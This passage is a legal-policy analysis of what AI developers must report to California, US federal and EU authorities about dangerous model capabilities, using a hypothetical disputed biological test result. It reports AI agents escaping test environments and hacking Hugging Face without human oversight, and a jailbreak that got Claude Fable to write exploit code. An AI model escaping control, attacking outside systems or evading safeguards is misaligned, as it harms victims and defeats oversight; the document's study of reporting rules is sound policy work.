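They may be too cautious about the last condition. It concerns risk rather than harm, and the agents had just carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped the developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier indications that its models were breaking out of their test environments. But all the conditions must hold at once, and it remains uncertain whether the one about deception does.

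California took the narrower view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and none of them triggered the law either. Other developers will probably rely on Snow's statement because it came from the office that receives the reports, although it is not a court ruling.

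A biological finding is a weaker candidate for a reportable incident than the breach, since it involves no escape, victim or deception. OpenAI provided a real example of an unreported capability, though in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that less than a month after the breach, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, although the company's own wording at that point was that it could not rule this out. The incident provisions of SB 53 did not require the announcement, because it concerned what an unreleased model could do.

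Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to greater danger, until they have the details that the report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on how much the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their candidates for reporting include unexpected information, safety and security failures, and signs of advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology.

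They would keep the narrow, harm-based categories for more burdensome disclosures and require only a short notice for the rest. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because a date and a brief summary would not have answered the main questions about the Hugging Face breach, such as how secure the sandbox was and how long OpenAI took to notice. For many events, including that breach, they think a slower or periodic schedule would do, so that staff can deal with the problem first. That schedule would work badly for a biological finding made shortly before a release, because a periodic report could easily arrive after the model is out.

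The breach has increased pressure for change. OpenAI asked California in August to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect the public* (2026) reports that in September Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in calling for an industry-wide safety pact. An agreement among companies would not by itself change what they must report.

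### Filings so far

The public cannot look up whether any developer has filed an incident report in California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the internal-use summaries. The first official account will be the anonymised annual summary due on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no summary filed. CalMatters points out that the anonymity will prevent readers from learning which models were involved.

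### The running case under state law

Suppose the developer in the running case is a large frontier developer and day 0 falls in October 2026. Only California's law is in force on that date.

The result on day 0 does not start any deadline. Giving the tester access was not deployment, so no transparency report is due yet. The finding is not a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to file an incident report even if it accepted the disputed result in full. The tester could submit the result through the public portal if its confidentiality agreement allowed it, but the office would not have to read the submission.

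A quarterly summary might be due before day 30 or up to two months after it. The developer would include the finding only if it treated the finding as part of an assessment of internal use.

On day 30 the developer must publish its transparency report. If the tester's work formed part of the assessments under the developer's framework, the developer has to summarise the result and the tester's involvement in the report. California's officials would then learn of the finding on the day of the release, from a public document written by the developer. If the finding meant the model had crossed a threshold in the framework, the developer would also have to apply the safeguards it had promised or risk a penalty. But the developer makes the initial judgement about whether the model has crossed the threshold, and this developer thinks the tester is wrong.

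If the same events took place in 2027, New York and Illinois would get no incident report either, unless New York had made a rule on findings by then. The definition of an incident doesn't cover findings. If it did, a report would be due by day 15 in California and by about day 3 in the other two states, well before the release.

The developer might not have to report even if the facts were worse. If a thief copied the version without safeguards on day 10, the developer would have no incident to report unless the theft led to death or bodily injury. The developer might also have nothing to report if, on day 60, a customer used the released model to make a biological weapon that killed three people, with no theft, deception by the model, or loss of user control. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, the developer would not have to report those deaths, because harm from a catastrophic risk means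 more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

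## What does the US federal government learn?

As of early December 2026, no federal AI law requires a developer to tell the US government that a model has a dangerous capability. On 2 December, Keith (2026) still described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Federal officials learn of a finding if a company chooses to share it, if their own testers get access to the model, or if someone with good contacts warns them. In June 2026, one such warning led the Commerce Department to impose export controls on two Anthropic models three days after their release.

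### The duty that ended in 2025

For a little over a year, some AI companies had a duty to report to the US federal government. President Biden created it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to give the government the results of their red-team tests. Until officials had written guidance on such testing, companies had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

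Companies therefore had to report a finding even if no harm had occurred. It was less clear whether an outside organisation's finding counted, because the order referred to tests the company had conducted.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. Congress had not written the duty into a statute, so a new president could end it without Congress's approval.

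### Testing by agreement

The federal government now learns about dangerous AI capabilities mainly through models that companies voluntarily submit to the Commerce Department's testing office. Most of the documents discussed here call the office by its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in spring 2026 to do the same. The agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. A company that discovered a dangerous capability in its own model could legally release the model without submitting it to CAISI.

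Little is public about what happens to the results. The Next Web could only presume that CAISI's evaluations had informed policy decisions. No statute establishes the arrangement or requires the office to publish a worrying result, pass it to a biosecurity agency or warn other developers. The office also depends on the White House's goodwill. The White House pushed out the office's chosen director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his link to the company.

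In June 2026 President Trump added to the existing voluntary arrangements with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

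The order is of little use for biology because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but exceptional at virology would fall outside the framework, although its developer could still offer it to CAISI. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

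### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

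The information reached officials informally through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

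A finding seems to have prompted the letter, but the evidence comes from Anthropic and the press. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government attributed the discovery to a "trusted partner", which CNN learned was Amazon.

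The finding also differed from the one in the running case because it concerned cybersecurity rather than biology, and a released model rather than an unreleased one. The researchers had tested whether Fable's safeguards held, and officials feared that a user who bypassed them would have Mythos's capabilities.

Anthropic disputed that. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, although it reports that CAISI's researchers also judged Fable's safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

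Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Voluntary testing had not prevented this. In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A tip from a large company later led to Fable's removal from the market. A small nonprofit with a better-supported finding might struggle to be taken as seriously.

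Commerce's legal authority is also doubtful. Commerce cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown says it is novel to treat a model itself as a controlled item, or remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

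Even if the courts uphold it, an export control is a poor way to respond to a biological finding. It restricts foreigners' access, so an American novice could lawfully keep using the model. The June order affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The rule on military intelligence services has little to do with an amateur trying to make a pathogen.

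Anthropic afterwards promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. The promise to notify would not obviously cover an outside tester's report on what a model can do with its safeguards off, because such a report is neither a jailbreak nor misuse. Government testers might find the same capability themselves if they looked for it in time.

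### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward at least five proposals that would entitle the government to information about dangerous models. None had become law by early December, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will need to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
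| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, theft of weights, near misses | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Commerce | 7 days | Introduced June 2026; two cosponsors by late August |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte-Trahan draft) | Safety incidents; hazards found by licensed auditors | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | CAISI | 15 days for incidents | Never introduced; core moved into the FRONTIER Act |
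| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Critical safety incidents, most of which require no harm | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | A new under secretary at Commerce | 72 hours | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Safety incidents | Companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue | Politico names none | Politico names none | Unveiled July 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | A plan to deploy an advanced system | Developers | Energy Department | Before deployment | Introduced September 2025 |

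The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), sponsored by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the only one of the five that clearly makes a biological capability reportable in itself. It covers "capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of biological weapons. The model must do this by helping people who would otherwise lack such capabilities, on a scale or at a level that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The duty to report applies even if nobody has been hurt, and the text does not limit it to released models.

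The bill exempts attempts to deceive people or escape their control when the behaviour appears only because an evaluation was designed to provoke it. The exemption does not extend to weapons capabilities, so a developer could not use it to avoid reporting a biological finding from a test. The bill also covers near misses, where a serious harm was likely but something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck, prevented it.

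The duty applies only to models that Commerce designates, under rules it would have 180 days to write. Commerce must give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that the bill makes reportable. This is somewhat circular, because officials might need to know that a model is dangerous before they could require its developer to report it. The bill allows Commerce to avoid this problem by setting a threshold based on something easier to observe, such as computing power.

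The federal bill would give a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that there is something to report. This wording is weaker than New York's, under which the deadline runs from when there are facts that *support* a reasonable belief. Read literally, the federal bill requires the developer to hold the belief, so a company that sincerely thought its tester was mistaken could argue that its seven days had never begun. Commerce could respond that no reasonable company would have dismissed the result. The bill would let it demand the developer's records and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, but Commerce would first have to suspect that something had gone unreported.

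Moran's bill is meant to make reporting less risky for companies. A report could not be used as evidence against the developer that filed it, or as grounds for regulating that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Commerce could still use the information to prevent a danger, and could share it with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. But the bill gives Commerce no power to stop a release.

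Congress would hear within 48 hours only about reports that present an "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes the 48-hour rule as also covering evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill's text has no such category. It is unclear whether an alarming capability in a model weeks from release would count as an imminent risk.

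Moran's office published praise from two AI safety groups and no criticism, but there are reasonable objections to the bill. Its "could materially enable" standard is close to "cannot rule out" and has the same main drawback, which is that it would require a report with almost every major release. The bill also relies entirely on developers to report. It imposes no duty on outside testers and does not protect them if they speak up. As of 24 August, PRIA's tracking page for the bill, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, listed two Democratic cosponsors and no votes.

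#### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started with a much broader draft. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes its plan for private auditors licensed by CAISI. If an auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or face a penalty of up to $1 million. Depending on what counted as a hazard, developers could have had to report an outsider's finding.

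The industry group NetChoice warned that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets, and the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that its rules would mean much without federal staff to enforce them. The strongest objections were to a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the ban to have state measures struck down in court.

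Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. They shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. They also made unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control reportable even when no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable under the bill, but a biological test result would not be.

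Two other parts of the bill come closer to covering a dangerous capability found in testing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one used only inside the company, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Auditors of the very largest developers would have to refer such a risk to Commerce within 72 hours. A biosecurity organisation licensed as one of those auditors would therefore have a legal duty to report, which today's contracted testers do not have. It would still have to show that the risk was imminent, which is hard when the model is not yet available to anyone who might misuse it.

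The FRONTIER Act would also override state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), section 9(b) of the bill as introduced bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The effect on findings would be limited, because none of those laws makes a finding reportable as an incident. But California would probably lose its transparency reports, and New York could hardly use its rulemaking power to require developers to report findings.

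On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so her version has better prospects than the original. If its reporting duty still leaves out findings, states could at least add them.

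People still disagree about how much should be left to the states. At the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued that differing state rules are costly for companies, especially small ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Schruers's point about small firms is weaker here because few of them train models above 10^26 operations.

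#### Shutdown powers and evaluation before release

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, is aimed at emergencies. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Possible triggers include concealment of capabilities by a model, evasion of a shutdown order, loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. Companies would have to report incidents, but a model that openly gave good answers about virology would not meet any of the triggers Politico lists. The bill could also make American models harder to sell abroad. Foreign governments were already uneasy about US control over models they rely on, and Secretary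 of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government examine every advanced model before deployment, whether or not anyone had found a problem. Developers would have to give an Energy Department programme detailed information about each system, including its weights, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post published by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. A developer could not avoid scrutiny by disputing a test result, because the duty would not depend on one. But the government would then hold copies of the most capable models, an attractive target for thieves. The post's author, writing personally rather than for the institute, supports the bill but regrets that it requires nothing before training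 or internal use.

### The running case under federal rules

Suppose first that only the voluntary route exists, as it does now, and that the developer has an agreement with CAISI. The office may already have the model on day 0 and could be running its own biology tests. Because the agreement is voluntary, the developer has no legal duty to pass on the tester's result, and it may see little reason to if it thinks the result is wrong. The model might never qualify for the 30 days of access under the June executive order, because the qualifying benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

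If CAISI learned of the finding and agreed with it, CAISI could urge the developer to wait but could not block the release on day 30. The Secretary of Commerce could try sending another export control letter. The developer could challenge the letter in court, and would have a stronger case than Anthropic if the concern was misuse by a novice inside the United States.

If Congress had passed H.R. 9477 and Commerce's rules covered the model, the outcome would depend on whether the developer accepted the tester's result as evidence of serious weapons uplift. If it did, it would have to report by day 7, more than three weeks before the release. If Commerce then judged the risk to be imminent, congressional leaders would know by day 9. Commerce could pass the report to the intelligence agencies, but the bill sets up no channel for warning other developers.

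This developer does not accept the result. To justify not reporting it, the developer could argue that it does not believe the model has the capability, or that helping novices with one laboratory task falls short of materially enabling a weapon. The tester could not file the statutory report in the developer's place. If neither told Commerce, officials would have no reason to ask for the records before day 30.

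## What must developers report in the European Union?

Under European rules, a regulator would probably learn of the finding in the running case, but not before the model's release. The AI Act legally binds any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It requires developers to notify the European Commission about their most powerful models and to report serious harm. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign the Code also promise to send the AI Office a file on each new model that includes the results of dangerous-capability tests.

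### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, affecting, for example, public health or security. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a model had such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

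The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria, or of learning that the model will meet them. The developer must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, and may argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.

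This notice can be due early. According to *Recital 112*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers allocate computing power well before a large training run, so they can often tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold. A notice sent at that point cannot include a biological finding, because there is no finished model to test. Even a later notice only has to show that the model belongs in the category.

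A test result could matter more for a model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Its criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities. If testers found that a fairly small general-purpose model was unusually good at virology, the panel could use their result to argue for designation. If the Commission agreed, the developer would have to wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider.

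Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) adds that the developer must evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, and may use its own staff or outside testers. Article 55 therefore requires developers to look for dangerous capabilities, but it requires prompt reporting only of serious incidents.

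The Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms, and a single death is enough. The "catastrophic risk" branch of California's definition sets a much higher threshold. A biological finding meets neither threshold because it involves no harm.

### Deadlines for incidents

The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets deadlines by type of harm in its Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

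| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

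The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report describes the harm, the events that led to it and the developer's response. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a template for these reports. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

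The five-day category seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face, which California's office decided was not reportable. But the Act's list of harms does not mention cyberattacks, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could therefore argue that a breach is a serious incident only if it also caused one of those harms.

The Code also requires developers to consider near misses when they assess risk, and to include any relevant data on them in a report about a later incident. A near miss does not require its own incident report, and a tester's finding would be unlikely to count as a near miss.

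### The Model Report

Developers report a biological finding to the AI Office through the Model Report instead. The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of four risks that developers must always assess. This includes the risk that a model makes it significantly easier for people to make such weapons, which is close to what testers mean by biological uplift.

Before releasing a model, the developer must complete a full assessment and conclude that the model's risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria in advance, mostly as measurable levels of capability, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. A serious disagreement with an outside tester would be a good reason to widen the margin.

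The Model Report explains the decision. Several of its parts could contain a biological finding:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the testers ran and scored each test and how the model compared with humans
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out
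- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision
- any available reports from those evaluators

A developer could not leave out an alarming result just because it disagreed with it. It could argue that the test was so flawed that the result was irrelevant to understanding the risk, but that would be difficult if a qualified evaluator had done the test as part of the developer's own assessment. The natural course would be to include the result and explain why the developer thinks it is wrong. AI Office staff could then compare the two positions and check the samples as well as the developer's summary.

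The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the developer. The report gives the office much more information than California gets from its redacted transparency reports. The exception could matter for biology, because a US agency might classify a test result and prevent an American developer from sharing it with the office.

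Samwald and colleagues require the developer to submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. This timing is the weak point, because the AI Office may first read about a finding on the day of the release. The developer does not need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

A developer may take up to 15 more business days to send the report if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit the evaluation results and the outside testers' reports. The AI Office could therefore have the developer's reasons for accepting the risk without most of the evidence for about three weeks after a release. The interim report must still describe how outside evaluators' input informed the decision,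 which would give officials a hint of any dispute.

#### Findings after release

A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. This could be a serious incident, a near miss, an improvement in the model, or a better test suggesting that the original assessment was wrong. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

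A convincing finding of biological risk made after release would therefore require an update even if nobody had been harmed. But the developer only has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before it releases the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

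### When the Code expects outside testing

The Act by itself lets developers do all their testing in-house. Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. This mainly helps developers of smaller or cheaper versions. A new flagship model that did better on virology questions would normally not qualify. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it has not gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

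The other exception applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not appoint any. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks, and explain in the Model Report why it had no outside evaluator.

The figure of 20 business days also appears in the guidance on testing time, which describes at least that long as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This is an example, so a shorter test does not automatically break the Code, but a developer would need a good explanation for a much shorter one. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, a fifth of the suggested time. Testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

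Whether a paid contractor counts as independent is less clear. The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free from its control. A nonprofit with many funders could probably accept one developer's contract and still qualify, but a small company that earns most of its income from that developer might not. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and presented a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

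#### What testers can send directly

Measure 7.3 gives outside testers a limited way to send information directly to the AI Office. The developer must describe the access and other resources it gave to outside evaluators, or arrange for the evaluators to send that information themselves when the developer submits its Model Report. A tester could explain that it had only four days, or that it never received a version without safeguards, which would help officials judge a reassuring result. The measure does not cover the tester's findings or let the tester write to the AI Office before the Model Report is submitted.

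Measure 7.4 of the Code requires the developer to include outside evaluators' reports in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Evaluators also keep control over the publication of their findings. A developer and an evaluator could therefore sign an agreement that keeps the evaluator's report out of the Model Report. If the confidentiality clause protects only the developer, the developer can waive it, but the Code does not require this.

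This limit covers the tester's own report but does not clearly cover the results. Developers must separately provide "all results" of relevant evaluations, with no exception for private confidentiality agreements, so the AI Office should still learn the scores and the main conclusion. But it might learn them only in the developer's words, without the tester's reasoning, caveats and judgement of how serious the problem is. In a dispute, an official would most want to read those parts. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them, since EU law already requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential.

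### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to biological findings. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Under *Article 55*, it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its obligations. It could send the AI Office something like a Model Report, but it has not promised to send one by the day of release or to include outside testers' reports. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not guarantee that a company complies.

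### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far above California's limit.

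The Commission can also keep a model off the market. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). US officials have no comparable power designed for AI models, and had to use export controls against Anthropic in June. The AI Office can act on a biological finding only if it knows about it, so the late deadline for the Model Report matters more.

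So far, the Commission's known enforcement steps are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first request to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates it to 29 August. Some requests concerned copyright, and others covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation if the answers are not enough.

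Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and said that the Commission had also sent guidance on how to carry out outside evaluations. Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the two had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Constantin relied on Euronews for this and had not verified it independently.

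#### Does the Act apply during testing?

The investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing, which also matters for findings. Some lawyers argue that it does not. The definition printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu gives some support for this view, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

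Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, agree with the lawyers on this point and call it a gap. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Regnier rejects their reading and says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase on if a developer experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

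Neither version covers an ordinary biological finding, where the tester has read the model's answers but the model has not escaped and the EU market has not been affected. If the Commission won its argument against OpenAI and Anthropic, it would gain power over escapes during testing, but it would still get test results mainly through Model Reports.

Capacity also limits the AI Office, which has around 125 staff for all its work. Benifei thinks this is far too few. After the US export controls, it took months for the EU to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing, and an EU official acknowledged that this could happen again. An evaluation by the AI Office is therefore unlikely to settle a dispute between a developer and a tester within a few weeks.

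The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two other sources of information: a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with developers. The Code also includes a promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test released models under certain conditions.

### The running case under European rules

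Suppose the developer has signed the Safety and Security chapter and plans to release the model in the EU on day 30. It probably sent its Article 52 notice months earlier, when it planned the training run.

The result on day 0 does not start a reporting deadline, but the developer must take it into account before release because the Code requires a full assessment of biological risk. The developer may still conclude that the tester is wrong and the risk acceptable. If the tester started on day 0 and had the suggested 20 business days, it would finish on about day 28, leaving the developer two days to consider the final result.

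On day 30 the developer must give the AI Office its Model Report, including the disputed result and its reasons for going ahead. The confidentiality agreement might keep the tester's own report out of it. If the developer uses the extension, the AI Office gets an interim report on day 30 and the evaluation results by about day 51, when customers have had the model for three weeks. The AI Office could then ask for more samples, test the model or restrict it. It could also ask questions before day 30, but it would need some reason to ask about this particular model.

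European rules differ more from California's in more serious cases. If a thief copied the model's weights on day 10, the developer would have five days under the Code to report the theft, even if nobody was injured. The developer might argue that the Act did not yet apply. If a customer used the released model to make a biological weapon that killed three people on day 60, the developer would have ten days to report the deaths after learning that the model was involved. In California, it might not have to report them.

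If the developer had not signed the Code, the Act would still require it to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The AI Office could demand the results, but the developer would not have promised to send a Model Report on day 30.

The developer might also release the model only in the United States, or keep it for its own use. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers that place them on the EU market, so no Model Report would be due, however serious the finding. A European launch six months after the American one would delay the report to the AI Office by six months. A pathogen made with the model's help could reach Europe in the meantime. The Commission might then claim that the Act applied because of the effect on the EU market, but only after an incident had occurred.

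## What may or must a contracted tester report?

A contracted tester is often the first outsider to learn that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability. No federal statute, EU rule or frontier AI law in California, New York or Illinois requires the tester to tell a government about it. The tester's access agreement may even forbid such a report.

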